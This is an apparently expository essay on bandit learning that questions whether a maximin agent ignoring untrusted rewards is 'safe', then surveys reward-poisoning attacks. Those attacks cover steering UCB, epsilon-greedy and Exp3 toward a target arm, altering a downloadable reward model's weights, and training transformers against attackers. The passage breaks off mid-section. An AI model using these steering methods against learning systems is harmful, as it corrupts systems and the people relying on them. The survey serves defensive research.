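# Why ignoring rewards from an untrusted source counts as safety in bandit-style learning agents

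## Bandits, exploration and rewards that cannot be trusted

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each round, an agent picks one option, called an arm, from a fixed set and receives a reward. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible over many rounds, without knowing at the start which arms give high rewards. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine, because the agent is like a gambler choosing among several machines that look the same but pay differently. The original application was medical trials, with drugs as the arms and patients' health as the reward. Websites now use the same mathematics to choose headlines and advertisements.

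Bandits are also the simplest case of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. That makes them a convenient place to study a problem in AI safety, which is how an agent should behave when it has no reason to trust whatever sets its rewards. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) defends an agent that would keep choosing the arm with the better guaranteed reward even if the other arm repeatedly gave higher rewards. Whether that counts as safe depends on what an agent can learn from a reward.

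### Rounds, arms and feedback

The basic model has K arms and T rounds. In each round the agent picks an arm and observes a reward, usually a number between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two arms, A and B, and each pull gives a reward of either 0 or 1. The probability of getting a 1 is 0.4 for arm A and 0.6 for arm B, but the agent does not know these numbers. After ten rounds it might have pulled A six times and got a 1 three times, and pulled B four times and got a 1 twice. Both arms then have an average reward of 0.5, so the agent cannot yet tell that B's expected reward is 50% higher than A's.

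The agent in this example sees only the reward from the arm it chose, which is bandit feedback. Under full feedback, it would also see the reward that every other arm would have given in that round. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) illustrates the difference with a news website and an investor. The website shows a visitor one headline and gets no data on whether another would have drawn a click. The investor buys one stock in the morning and can look up the prices of all the others that evening. Bandit feedback is harder to learn from because the agent can learn about an arm only by using a round to try it.

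### Where the rewards come from

The reward mechanism is whatever determines each arm's reward, such as chance, a person, a program or an opponent. Bandit theory mostly works with two assumptions about this mechanism. *The best of both worlds* (Bubeck and Slivkins, 2012) describes them as the two main settings in the non-Bayesian literature.

In a stochastic bandit, such as the one with arms A and B above, each arm has its own fixed probability distribution of rewards, and every pull is an independent draw from it. Past rewards are therefore good evidence about future ones, and the average reward over many pulls settles near the arm's true average.

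In an adversarial bandit, the rewards can be anything. Theorists treat them as if an adversary had chosen them to fool the learner, but the term "adversary" also covers weather, fashion and other processes nobody has managed to model. An oblivious adversary ignores what the agent does, while an adaptive one responds to it. Slivkins gives some harmless examples of adaptive mechanisms, such as a shop's discount on a new product winning over customers who would later pay full price, or bidders in a repeated auction changing their habits as they learn the rules.

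In the standard model, as described in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025), even an adaptive adversary must fix the reward of every arm before the agent picks one in that round. The adversary can take all earlier pulls into account, but it has to anticipate the current one and cannot withdraw the reward after seeing it.

### Regret against the best fixed arm

A total reward of 54 may be excellent on one bandit and poor on another, so theorists compare the agent with a benchmark. The usual one is an imaginary player who knows which single arm is best and pulls it in every round. If μ(a) is the average reward of arm a, μ\* the highest of these averages and a_t the arm the agent picks in round t, then regret against the best fixed arm is

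R(T) = μ\* · T − [μ(a_1) + μ(a_2) + … + μ(a_T)].

If arm A gives an average reward of 0.4 and arm B gives 0.6, always pulling B for 100 rounds earns 60 on average. An agent that pulls A 30 times and B 70 times earns 30 × 0.4 + 70 × 0.6 = 54, so its regret against the best fixed arm is 6, or 0.2 for each pull of A. An agent that chooses by coin toss loses 0.1 per round on average and never improves, so its regret is 10 after 100 rounds and 1,000 after 10,000. An agent counts as learning if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because its average loss per round then shrinks towards zero.

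In an adversarial bandit the arms have no true averages, so the benchmark becomes the best arm in hindsight, the one that offered the largest total reward over all the rounds. This works well against an oblivious adversary, but it is harder to interpret against an adaptive one, because the rewards on offer can depend on the agent's earlier choices. Slivkins describes a case where arm 2 looks much better as long as the algorithm always chooses arm 1, while arm 1 might have looked better had the algorithm always chosen arm 2. Low regret against the best arm in hindsight therefore does not show that the agent did as well as it could have.

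### Why a learner explores

The obvious strategy is greedy, which means trying each arm once and then always pulling the arm with the best average so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the first pull of A pays and the first pull of B does not. B's average is then 0, while A's average starts at 1 and can never fall to 0 because it includes a win. The greedy agent therefore never pulls B again, and it loses 0.2 per round for as long as it plays. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* illustrates the same problem with a famished bird that has three levers. The bird settles on the lever that looks best at the moment, so it never finds the one that gives more seeds.

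The remedy is exploration, which means sometimes pulling an arm that looks worse to learn more about it. Three standard rules do this in different ways.

Epsilon-greedy pulls a random arm with small probability ε and otherwise pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far. If ε shrinks at the right rate, regret against the best fixed arm after t rounds is of order t^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of arms.

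Upper confidence bound rules choose arms by optimistic estimates of their average reward. UCB1, the best known of them, adds a bonus of √(2 log T / n) to each arm's average, where T is the total number of rounds and n is the number of times the agent has pulled that arm, and then pulls the arm with the highest total. Over 1,000 rounds, an arm that has averaged 0.55 in 100 pulls scores about 0.92, and an arm that has averaged only 0.40 in 10 pulls scores about 1.58. UCB1 pulls the second arm because its average is based on fewer pulls and is therefore less certain. With K arms, UCB1's regret against the best fixed arm is at most of order √(KT log T), and Slivkins proves that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(KT) on every stochastic bandit.

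Thompson sampling starts from a prior, a probability distribution over what the arms' true average rewards might be, and updates it after every reward. In each round it draws one guess at random from the updated distribution and pulls the arm that would be best if the guess were true. An arm with a 10% chance of being the best gets 10% of the pulls.

All of this assumes that a bad pull only loses a little reward. If one of the arms is a trap, an action whose harm later good choices cannot make up for, then trying every arm even once causes that harm.

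Greedy choice and UCB1 are deterministic once they have a rule for breaking ties, so an adversary who knows the rule can predict each pull. In a game with two arms, the adversary can set the reward to 0 on the arm about to be pulled and 1 on the other. The agent then gets no reward over the whole game, although at least one arm would have given a reward in at least half the rounds. Slivkins concludes that a learner in this setting has to randomise. Exp3 does this by keeping a weight for each arm, shifting weight towards arms that have given high rewards, and picking at random according to the weights. Its regret against the best arm in hindsight grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, whatever the rewards are. Bubeck and Slivkins built a single algorithm that comes close to the best possible rate on both stochastic and adversarial rewards. Learning from rewards can therefore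 still be useful when an adversary may have set them. But the guarantee covers the total reward in hindsight, not whether an arm that has given high rewards so far will do so in the next round.

### Choosing without probabilities

Thompson sampling needs a prior, and sometimes an agent has nothing to base one on. Aryal and colleagues distinguish this situation, called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, from ordinary uncertainty, in which the agent can reasonably assign probabilities. A gambler at a roulette wheel faces ordinary uncertainty, because he knows the odds even though he doesn't know where the ball will land. If he plays a machine that a stranger may be adjusting from the back room, he faces Knightian uncertainty, because he has no grounds for assigning probabilities.

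The maximin rule is one way to choose in that position. For each arm, the agent finds the lowest expected reward it could have under any mechanism the agent considers possible. It then picks the arm with the highest such minimum. The table shows a new pair of arms, C and D, and two mechanisms that might be setting their rewards.

| | Expected reward if the mechanism is friendly | Expected reward if the mechanism is hostile | Lowest | Average at even odds |
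|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Arm D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.45 |

A maximin agent picks D because its worst-case reward is 0.4, compared with 0.1 for C. An agent that gives each mechanism a probability of one half and maximises expected reward picks C, since 0.50 is more than 0.45. If q is this agent's probability for the friendly mechanism, C is worth 0.1 + 0.8q and D is worth 0.4 + 0.1q, so the agent prefers C exactly when q is above 3/7, or about 0.43. An agent under Knightian uncertainty cannot say whether q is above or below that threshold, but the maximin rule does not require it to. The first column shows that if the mechanism is friendly, the maximin agent earns 0.4 less in every round than it would by choosing C.

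The rule protects the agent against low reward, but not necessarily against high regret, which is an arm's shortfall from the better arm under the same mechanism. D falls short by 0.4 if the mechanism is friendly, and C by 0.3 if it is hostile. An agent that minimizes its largest possible regret would therefore pick C, while the rule picks D. Both agents plan for the worst case, but one measures it by reward and the other by regret. Kosoy, whose bandits attach to each arm a set of possible distributions (a credal set), adapts the benchmark to the rule by comparing the learner with the maximin arm instead of the best arm in hindsight.

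*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example of how much harm a bad prior can do. An agent that maximises expected reward can take an action that reduces its reward and in fact achieves nothing. Its observations spell out, in Morse code, an offer of a long run of rewards if it keeps taking that action until a certain turn. When that turn comes, the rewards don't arrive and a new offer appears. Under certain priors, the agent keeps accepting these offers for most of its life. The prior has to be rather contrived for this to happen, but the agent makes no error of reasoning, because each time it chooses the action with the highest expected reward given its beliefs.

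Rewards can mislead an agent, just as messages can. Suppose the agent pulls arm C ten times and gets a reward nine times. If C's chance of giving a reward had been 0.1 throughout, a run this good would occur about once in a hundred million tries. So if the mechanism stays the same from round to round, the agent can conclude that C is the better arm. But if the mechanism can change, the rewards may be a lure. Someone may have set C's chance of giving a reward to 0.9 to attract the agent, planning to lower it to 0.1 later. The ten results are equally probable whether C is a good arm or a lure of this kind. By Bayes' rule, they therefore leave the relative odds of the two explanations unchanged, and under Knightian uncertainty the agent had no such odds to start with. The agent must decide whether to keep pulling C without knowing why it gave so many rewards.

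## The argument and the two-armed bandit that illustrates it

Aryal and colleagues argue that an agent should not follow high rewards when it knows nothing about the process behind them. They illustrate this with a two-armed bandit in which each arm gives a reward of 0 or 1. Arm 1 gives a 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent knows only these ranges. At the start of every round, an unknown process picks both probabilities anew within them. The process may change over time, and it may be an opponent trying to hurt the agent.

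Their infra-Bayesian agent is a maximin agent that averages over what it can assign probabilities to and assumes the worst about the rest. Here it has nothing to average over, so it compares the arms' lowest expected rewards, called lower expectations. These are 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, so the agent pulls arm 2 in every round.

The agent would keep choosing arm 2 even if arm 1 had repeatedly given higher rewards. Aryal and colleagues call this the correct behaviour under Knightian uncertainty, for two reasons. First, the process picks new probabilities every round, so past rewards are no basis for predicting the next one. Second, an adversarial mechanism could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward when the agent chooses it. They conclude that staying with arm 2 is "the robust and safe strategy in this scenario".

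Past rewards can be informative even when each arm's probability is reset every round. If a process picked arm 1's probability anew each round, but always between 0.6 and 0.7, the arm's rewards would average about 0.65, and an agent could choose better by learning this. Past rewards are useless only if the agent has no grounds for expecting any regularity of this kind. Ignoring them is then good statistics, but it counts as safety only because someone might be using the rewards to steer the agent.

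### The premises

Written out in full, the safety argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The reward mechanism may be hostile, and the agent has no grounds for assigning a probability to this.
2. A hostile mechanism can steer a learner that follows rewards, by attaching a lure to the arm it wants the learner to choose.
3. The arm to which it steers the learner may be harmful.
4. The same lure cannot steer a maximin agent, because that agent chooses by guaranteed reward and the lure does not change the guarantees.
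5. Therefore a maximin agent is safer than a learner that follows rewards.

Aryal and colleagues make the argument in a couple of sentences, and the only harm they mention in it is a lower reward.

The premise about hostility is easy to accept, because it requires only that the agent cannot rule out an enemy. The maximin rule would recommend arm 2 even if there were no enemy. Kosoy describes the "opponent" in this kind of decision theory as a mathematical way of representing aversion to risks that the agent cannot quantify, and illustrates it with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. People offered a $100 prize for drawing a given colour usually value red and black equally within each urn, but they value both bets on the unknown urn less. No single probability can explain this, because if red has probability p, the two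 bets are worth 100p and 100(1 − p) dollars, which cannot both be less than $50. The maximin rule can explain it even if nobody suspects the person who filled the urn of malice. If the probability of red could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet on the unknown urn has a worst-case expected value of only $40.

The premise about steering requires the mechanism to be able to plan ahead. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* personifies the worst case as a deity called Murphy, who knows the agent's whole learning algorithm. Murphy can hold back for some turns to teach the agent a wrong lesson that allows greater harm later. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012), the adversary prepares its whole sequence of loss functions in advance, and each function can depend on the player's choices up to that round. A lure can therefore be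 a fixed rule, such as "arm 1 gives high rewards until the agent has pulled it a hundred times", and needs no intelligent opponent watching the game.

The premise that a lure cannot steer the maximin agent is true in this bandit because Aryal and colleagues' agent treats every probability in the ranges as possible in every round, whatever happened before. Its updating therefore never raises arm 1's lower expectation above 0.3. But this protection depends on the ranges being correct. If arm 2's probability could really fall to 0.2, the agent would still pull arm 2, and its true guarantee would be 0.2 instead of 0.4. Someone who could feed the agent false ranges could steer it as easily as someone who sets rewards can steer a greedy learner.

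### What each fixed choice can cost

Suppose regret is measured against whichever arm has the higher probability in each round. An agent that always pulls the same arm has the most regret when that arm's probability is at the bottom of its range and the other arm's is at the top. The table shows the four extreme combinations.

| Arm 1's probability | Arm 2's probability | Regret per round if always pulling arm 1 | Regret per round if always pulling arm 2 |
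|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |

The worst-case regret per round is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for always pulling arm 1 and 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 for always pulling arm 2. Over 1,000 rounds, the totals are 500 and 300. The maximin agent chose arm 2 based on the first row, where both arms are at their worst, but its regret there is zero. Its largest regret is in the third row, where arm 1 is good but the agent doesn't pull it.

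Aryal and colleagues compare their infra-Bayesian agent with classical Bayesian agents on this measure and find that its worst-case regret is lower. They also simulate one run of each agent in its own worst configuration. They acknowledge that regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so neither agent counts as learning by the usual standard.

The result depends heavily on the choice of classical agents. Each one's prior is a point mass at a corner of the allowed region, so it starts out certain that one row of the table is true. Three of the four rows favour arm 2, so an agent certain of any of those would behave exactly like the infra-Bayesian agent. Only an agent certain that arm 1's probability is 0.7 and arm 2's is 0.4 pulls arm 1, and its regret is 0.5 per round if the second row is true.

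Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a classical agent could have other priors, and that an agent with a uniform prior over the allowed region would also choose arm 2. Under that prior, arm 1 has an expected reward of 0.5 and arm 2 has 0.6, and there is only about a 28% chance that arm 1 is better. They argue that the ranges alone do not determine which prior a Bayesian agent should use, whereas a maximin agent can act on the ranges directly. That is a fair point about where priors come from, but the example is a mild test of it because an agent would need a fairly unusual prior to start with arm 1. Arm 2 has the higher minimum, maximum and midpoint. Always pulling arm 2 also has lower worst-case regret than always pulling arm 1, though mixing the arms at random could lower that regret further.

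The comparison also leaves the claim about steering untested. An agent that starts out certain can never revise its belief, because Bayes' rule leaves a probability of 1 at 1. The classical agent that pulls arm 1 did not choose it because of high rewards and would keep pulling it if the rewards stopped. It ignores rewards as completely as the infra-Bayesian agent does. Aryal and colleagues note that the experiment is not meant to show meaningful learning by either kind of agent. Testing the argument requires an agent that does follow rewards.

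### How the agent would come to see the lure

The story about arm 1 repeatedly giving higher rewards has a problem under bandit feedback, because an agent that has always pulled arm 2 has never seen a reward from arm 1. The mechanism could set arm 1's probability to 0.7 in every round without the agent knowing. The agent is not resisting a temptation, since nothing it has observed makes arm 1 look attractive.

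The lure works only if the agent has some other way of seeing arm 1's rewards. It might get full feedback, or it might have pulled arm 1 earlier, during a trial period or because its designers made it explore. It might also have inherited records from another agent that pulled arm 1.

A hostile mechanism can also cause those pulls by making arm 2 look bad. Suppose the Bayesian agent with the uniform prior wrongly assumes that each arm's reward probability stays fixed across rounds. It starts with arm 2, which it values at 0.6. If the mechanism holds arm 2 at 0.4, the agent might get 6 rewards in its first 15 pulls. Its estimate for arm 2 then falls to about 0.5, which is what it expects from the untried arm 1. After a few more unrewarded pulls, it switches to arm 1, and the mechanism can begin the lure. The maximin agent would not have switched, because it valued arm 2 at 0.4 from the start.

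The steering premise still holds, since in this bandit a mechanism can steer an ordinary learner even if the learner never observes a high reward from arm 1. The next question is how much the learner loses.

### Following a lure to the end

Suppose arm 1 gives an average reward of 0.7 per round for the first m rounds and 0.3 after that. A greedy agent starts on arm 1 and switches to arm 2 when its average reward so far falls to 0.4, the guaranteed value of arm 2.

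After k rounds at the lower rate, the agent has collected 0.7m + 0.3k over m + k rounds. Its average reaches 0.4 when

0.7m + 0.3k = 0.4(m + k),

which gives 0.3m = 0.1k, or k = 3m. So a lure that lasts 100 rounds keeps the agent on arm 1 for about 300 more. By then it has collected 70 + 90 = 160 over 400 rounds.

This is exactly what arm 2 guarantees over 400 rounds. The agent built up a surplus of 30 over that guarantee during the lure, then lost it at 0.1 per round over the 300 rounds after arm 1 went bad. The mechanism did steer the agent, which pulled arm 1 in every round, but the agent still ended with no less than the guarantee.

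Other comparisons give different results, as the totals over the same 400 rounds show.

| What the mechanism does | Greedy agent | Always pulling arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 pays 0.7 for 100 rounds, then 0.3; arm 2 pays 0.4 | 160 | 160 |
| Arm 1 pays 0.7 for 100 rounds, then 0.3; arm 2 pays 0.8 | 160 | 320 |
| Arm 1 pays 0.7 throughout; arm 2 pays 0.4 | 280 | 160 |

In the second row, the greedy agent earns 160 less than an agent that always pulls arm 2, or half as much. But the maximin rule guarantees only 0.4 per round, and the greedy agent gets that too. In the third row, arm 1's high rewards were genuine, and the maximin agent earns 120 less by ignoring them.

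Actual rewards are 0s and 1s, so chance will make the greedy agent leave arm 1 earlier or later than round 400. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact round or on the mechanism's schedule. Just before the agent's last pull of arm 1, its average is still at least 0.4, and that last pull gives at least 0. So when the agent leaves, its total is at most 0.4 below what arm 2 guarantees over the same rounds, however long the game lasts. The agent then stays on arm 2 because it gets no new evidence about arm 1.

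This reasoning does assume that the agent knows arm 2's guaranteed value. If it had to estimate that value from its own pulls, an unlucky start could keep it on arm 1 indefinitely, like the greedy agent with arms A and B, and it could lose 0.1 per round against the guarantee. Occasional exploration solves this problem. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a proof for an agent that usually takes the action with the best average so far, and tries the others at a rate that shrinks towards zero without ever stopping. Applied to this bandit, the proof goes as follows:

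- Exploration keeps sampling arm 2, so in the long run the agent's average from arm 2 cannot stay below 0.4, whatever the mechanism does.
- Apart from exploratory pulls, the agent pulls arm 1 only while arm 1's average is at least as high as arm 2's. The average reward from these choices therefore cannot stay below 0.4 either.
- Exploratory pulls may earn less, but they make up a smaller and smaller share of the total.

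The agent's average reward therefore ends up at 0.4 or above. The theorem covers any bandit in which each arm has a fixed credal set, so the result does not depend on the numbers Aryal and colleagues chose. However, it holds only in the long run, and the agent can have losses along the way.

The calculation also shows that a mechanism designed only to keep the agent's earnings low has no reason to use a lure, since it would have to give away a surplus before it could take it back. It could hold the greedy agent close to 0.4 per round just by keeping both arms at the bottom of their ranges. The lure is useful to someone who wants arm 1 pulled for some other reason, because 100 rounds of generous rewards produce 400 pulls.

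### What the premise about harm has to say

In this bandit, a mechanism can steer a learner without making it worse off than the maximin guarantee. The premise that the arm may be harmful must mean more than a risk of lower reward.

Lowering arm 1's reward much further after the lure does not by itself help the argument, because the agent then leaves sooner. If the reward dropped to 0 instead of 0.3, the greedy agent would leave after 75 more rounds instead of 300, again with an average of 0.4. The agent is protected because no single pull can do much damage before it has a chance to leave. If one pull of arm 1 could give a reward of −1,000, the agent might leave immediately afterwards, but the 30 it gained during the lure would offset little of the loss.

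Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, observe that nearly all theory of sequential decisions assumes that every error is recoverable, for example by bounding rewards. They warn that when this assumption fails, standard bandit algorithms that explore aggressively may cause irreparable damage. Errors are also recoverable in the interval bandit, since every reward is 0 or 1 and each round begins with the same two arms. It therefore leaves out the kind of harm that would make being lured dangerous. Aryal and colleagues include such harm only in a separate experiment, the trap bandit, where one arm can give a catastrophic reward.

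Harm can also go unrecorded in the rewards. Suppose each pull of arm 1 injures someone, and whoever controls the rewards sets its reward to 0.7 so that the agent keeps pulling it. The greedy agent's average reward would look excellent throughout. A stronger version of the third premise would cover both cases: the arm may do harm that later rewards cannot make up for, or harm that the rewards do not record.

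With that premise, steering becomes dangerous, but it is less clear that the maximin agent is safe. If a catastrophe is possible on arm 1 and the agent's credal set includes it, arm 1's lower expectation falls and the agent has a reason to avoid that arm. If the credal set omits the catastrophe, the agent avoids arm 1 only because that arm's lower expectation, 0.3, happens to be below the other arm's 0.4. If arm 1's range had started at 0.45, the same agent would have pulled the harmful arm in every round, even without a lure.

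## How a reward source can steer a learner

The greedy agent in the interval bandit was easy to steer, but it is one of the crudest learners. The premise that a reward source can steer a learner would be stronger if it also held for learners that explore, like UCB1, and learners designed to cope with adversarial rewards, like Exp3. Researchers have attacked both and tried similar methods on people.

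The attackers in this research either alter the reward the learner observes, leaving the real reward unchanged, or set the real reward itself. In the first case, a hacker could delete half the clicks on a headline before the website's algorithm counts them. The algorithm then learns from corrupted rewards, which differ from the true value of its actions. In the second case, the attacker is like a shop that offers a discount. The customer really does save money, even if the shop is using the discount to influence them.

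A regret guarantee applies to the rewards the learner observes, so low regret limits how badly the learner can do when those rewards are real. If someone has altered them, the learner can have low regret according to its own records and still lose heavily in reality.

### Making the other arms look worse

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sits between a stochastic bandit and the learner. After each pull, the attacker sees which arm the learner chose and the reward it produced, and can subtract any amount before passing the reward on. The attacker wants the learner to pull a target arm that is not the best one, while keeping the total size of the changes small. The attacker knows which algorithm the learner uses and how noisy the rewards are, but not the arms' average rewards.

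The attack is easiest to follow if the attacker does know the averages. Take the earlier arms A and B, which give a 1 with probability 0.4 and 0.6, and suppose the attacker wants the learner to pull A. The attacker randomly changes half of B's 1s to 0s, so B seems to pay 0.3 on average and A looks better by 0.1. Suppose the learner's algorithm keeps its regret on such a bandit below 50 over 10,000 rounds. Each pull of B adds 0.1 to the regret in the learner's records, so the learner can pull B at most 500 times. The attacker removes an average of 0.3 per pull of B, or at most 150 in total. The learner pulls A at least 9,500 times and loses an average of 0.2 each time compared with pulling B, for a total loss of at least 1,900.

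The attacker could instead make A look better by raising its observed average from 0.4 to 0.7. That would also put A ahead by 0.1, but the attacker would have to add an average of 0.3 to the reward every time the learner pulled A, for a total of at least 0.3 × 9,500 = 2,850. Lowering B requires much less total change because the attacker alters rewards only when the learner pulls B, and a successful attack makes those pulls rare.

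The same reasoning explains why the number of rewards an attacker must alter can grow so slowly. Good algorithms for stochastic bandits have regret of order log T over T rounds when the gaps between the arms are fixed, so they pull inferior arms only about log T times. An attacker who makes every arm except the target look inferior therefore has to alter only about log T rewards, and the learner spends nearly all its rounds on the target.

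An attacker who does not know the arms' true average rewards cannot rely on subtracting a fixed amount, because the attack fails if that amount is smaller than the largest gap it has to reverse. Jun and colleagues' attacker estimates the averages as it goes. Whenever the learner pulls an arm other than the target, the attacker subtracts just enough from the reward to bring that arm's observed average below the target's, with a safety margin for errors in the estimate. It does not change the target's own rewards, so the target's observed average becomes a more accurate estimate of its true average with every pull.

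Against epsilon-greedy, this attack makes the learner choose the target in every round except when it explores at random. The more the learner explores, the more manipulation the attack requires. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/t, exploratory pulls accumulate like log T, and so does the total manipulation. If ε shrinks like t^(−1/3), roughly the rate that gives regret of order t^(2/3), the same bound on total manipulation grows like T^(2/3).

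Against a version of UCB, Jun and colleagues prove that with high probability the learner pulls the other K − 1 arms at most

(K − 1) · (2 + (9σ²/Δ₀²) · log T)

times in total. Here σ measures the noise in the rewards and Δ₀ is an extra margin that the attacker chooses. With two arms and Δ₀ equal to σ, that is about 147 pulls in ten million rounds. Simulations gave even more lopsided results. UCB pulled the worse of two arms in all but 2 of ten million rounds under attack, compared with 156 times without it. Epsilon-greedy pulled the worse arm 9,994 times out of 10,000, compared with 6. UCB did so few other pulls because the attacker made a large alteration near the start, after which the better arm looked bad for a very long time.

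That large alteration is possible only because the analysis lets the attacker subtract any amount. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that bounded rewards, such as clicks, would need a new analysis. Their results also cover just two algorithms. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) gives a lower bound on how much an attacker must alter rewards to steer UCB, and suggests that UCB may be the easiest algorithm to exploit because others randomise their choices.

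### Why a guarantee against adversaries does not help

An attacker who alters the rewards can steer Exp3, even though it randomises and its regret guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) shows that the attack works because of this guarantee. The guarantee also covers the altered rewards, so Exp3 will do nearly as well as the best arm under those rewards. The attacker only has to make the target arm the best one under them.

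The attacker leaves the target arm's rewards alone and reports a reward of 0 for every other arm. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the target's reward is always at least ρ. Each pull of another arm then adds at least ρ to the learner's regret on the altered rewards. If the algorithm guarantees regret of at most M · T^α over T rounds, where M is a constant, it can pull other arms at most M · T^α/ρ times. Each alteration is at most 1, so the total alteration has the same bound. For Exp3, α is 1/2, so both bounds grow like the square root of T.

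The attacker doesn't need to know the rewards in advance or which algorithm the learner uses. The attack works better on learners with lower regret, because they abandon the sabotaged arms sooner.

In one test, the target arm gave a reward of 0.5 in every round and the other arm gave 1. Without an attack, Exp3 chose the target in about 1.5% of a million rounds. With the attack, it chose the target in 98.5% of them, and the attacker altered the rewards by an average of about 0.01 per round. Short games were harder to control. Over 1,000 rounds, Exp3 chose the target 81.5% of the time, and the attacker had to alter the rewards by 0.19 per round.

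Sabotaging the other arms isn't enough if the target gives no reward, since that can only make all the arms look equally worthless. In that case, Ma and Zhou's attacker also reports a small positive reward for the target, which shrinks as the game goes on. They tested this with a target that always gave 0 and another arm that always gave 1. Exp3 still chose the target in 92.4% of a million rounds, compared with 0.8% without the attack. The attacker altered rewards by an average of 0.11 per round, about ten times as much as for the target that gave 0.5.

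Ma and Zhou also prove a lower bound. An attacker whose method works on every algorithm with regret of order T^α must, on some bandit, change the rewards by a total of at least order T^α. Steering Exp3 with such a method therefore takes a larger total change than steering UCB with an attack designed for it, since √T grows faster than log T. But √T grows more slowly than T, so the attacker's average change per round tends to zero.

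Algorithms that resist corruption reduce the problem but don't remove it. Ma and Zhou tried ExpRb, a variant of Exp3 that allows for a limited amount of corruption. In the test where the target gave a reward of 0.5, ExpRb chose the target in 98.3% of rounds when it allowed for corruption of order √T, and in 63.2% when it allowed for T^0.9. Low regret is also the wrong goal for preventing steering. Suppose two products are equally popular and one seller gets a recommender system to show only theirs. The seller has steered the system completely, but the system has no regret because it gets as many clicks as it could have.

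### Altering the scorer before the learner starts

So far the attacker has had to intercept rewards while the learner plays. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-Dimensional Offline Bandits* (Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) studies an attacker that makes a single change before the learner starts. The bandit compares image generators. Each arm is a generator, the data are images it has already produced, and the rewards come from a reward model, a program that scores images. People often download such programs from public websites. The attacker cannot alter the images or the bandit algorithm, but it has a copy of the images and can change the reward model's numerical weights.

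UCB is deterministic, so an attacker who knows the order in which it will read the images can work out the whole run in advance. The simplest scorer computes a weighted sum of d features of an image. To make UCB prefer one arm to another in a given round, the attacker's changes to these weights must satisfy a linear inequality. With K arms and T rounds, dictating every choice takes (T − K)(K − 1) of these inequalities, or 194 for three arms and 100 rounds. Hosseini and colleagues prove that if d exceeds this number, some change to the weights satisfies them all with probability 1, as long as the images vary in every feature direction. Under stronger assumptions, the size of the change needed shrinks roughly like 1/√d. A scorer with more weights therefore gives the attacker more ways to get the desired result with a change too small to notice.

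The tests covered five image generators, using 30 prompts and two publicly available scorers. For about 80% of prompts, the attack succeeded 90% to 100% of the time. Even large random changes to the weights had almost no effect, so ordinary errors in a scorer are unlikely to do what the attack does. The attack also succeeded every time against two bandit algorithms built to withstand corruption. Those algorithms are designed for an attacker who tampers with rewards during the run, but here every reward comes from a scorer that is already compromised.

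The attack depends on knowing the order of the data. When Hosseini and colleagues shuffled half of it before the run, the success rate dropped considerably. They regard shuffling as a partial defence, and it works only if whoever runs the bandit can shuffle the data after the attacker has made the change.

### Training a learner to expect tampering

A more ambitious defence is to train the learner against attackers. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) do this with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. The network is first trained on many different bandits. It then learns each new bandit from the record of its pulls and rewards, without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Altering the rewards in that record can therefore mislead the network even after training.

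Each bandit in the test had five arms and lasted 500 rounds. The attacker could alter rewards in 40% of the rounds, within a limit on how far it shifted each arm. The robust version of the network trained alongside a population of attackers that learned to lower its true reward, and the network learned to find the best arm despite their changes. The table gives regret against the best arm, calculated from the true rewards. Choosing arms at random would give a regret of about 167.

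| Learner | No attack | Random alterations | Attacker trained against that learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 38.1 | 88.1 |
| Corruption-robust UCB | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |
| Transformer, ordinary training | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| Transformer, trained against attackers | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |

Training against attackers cut regret under attack by more than half but raised it by 1.5 when nobody attacked. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that the network learns what kinds of bandits are likely, so it can discount alterations that would make a bandit implausible.

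The protection failed against a stronger attacker that could adapt to what the learner had done so far. The robust network's regret rose to 88.1, about as bad as UCB's. Training against adaptive attackers lowered it to 37.1, but regret without an attack was then 21.3. All these attackers aimed only to lower the learner's reward, not to make it choose a particular arm, so the results are better evidence about harm than about steering. The method also needs the right answer during training, which is possible in a simulation but may not be elsewhere.

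### Paying with real rewards

Steering a learner is harder for an attacker who can only set real rewards, because the attacker has to give the learner something. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) show in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* how such an attacker can still profit. A seller offers one item per round to a buyer who uses a bandit algorithm to decide what to bid. The possible bids are the arms, and the reward is the item's value to the buyer minus the price.

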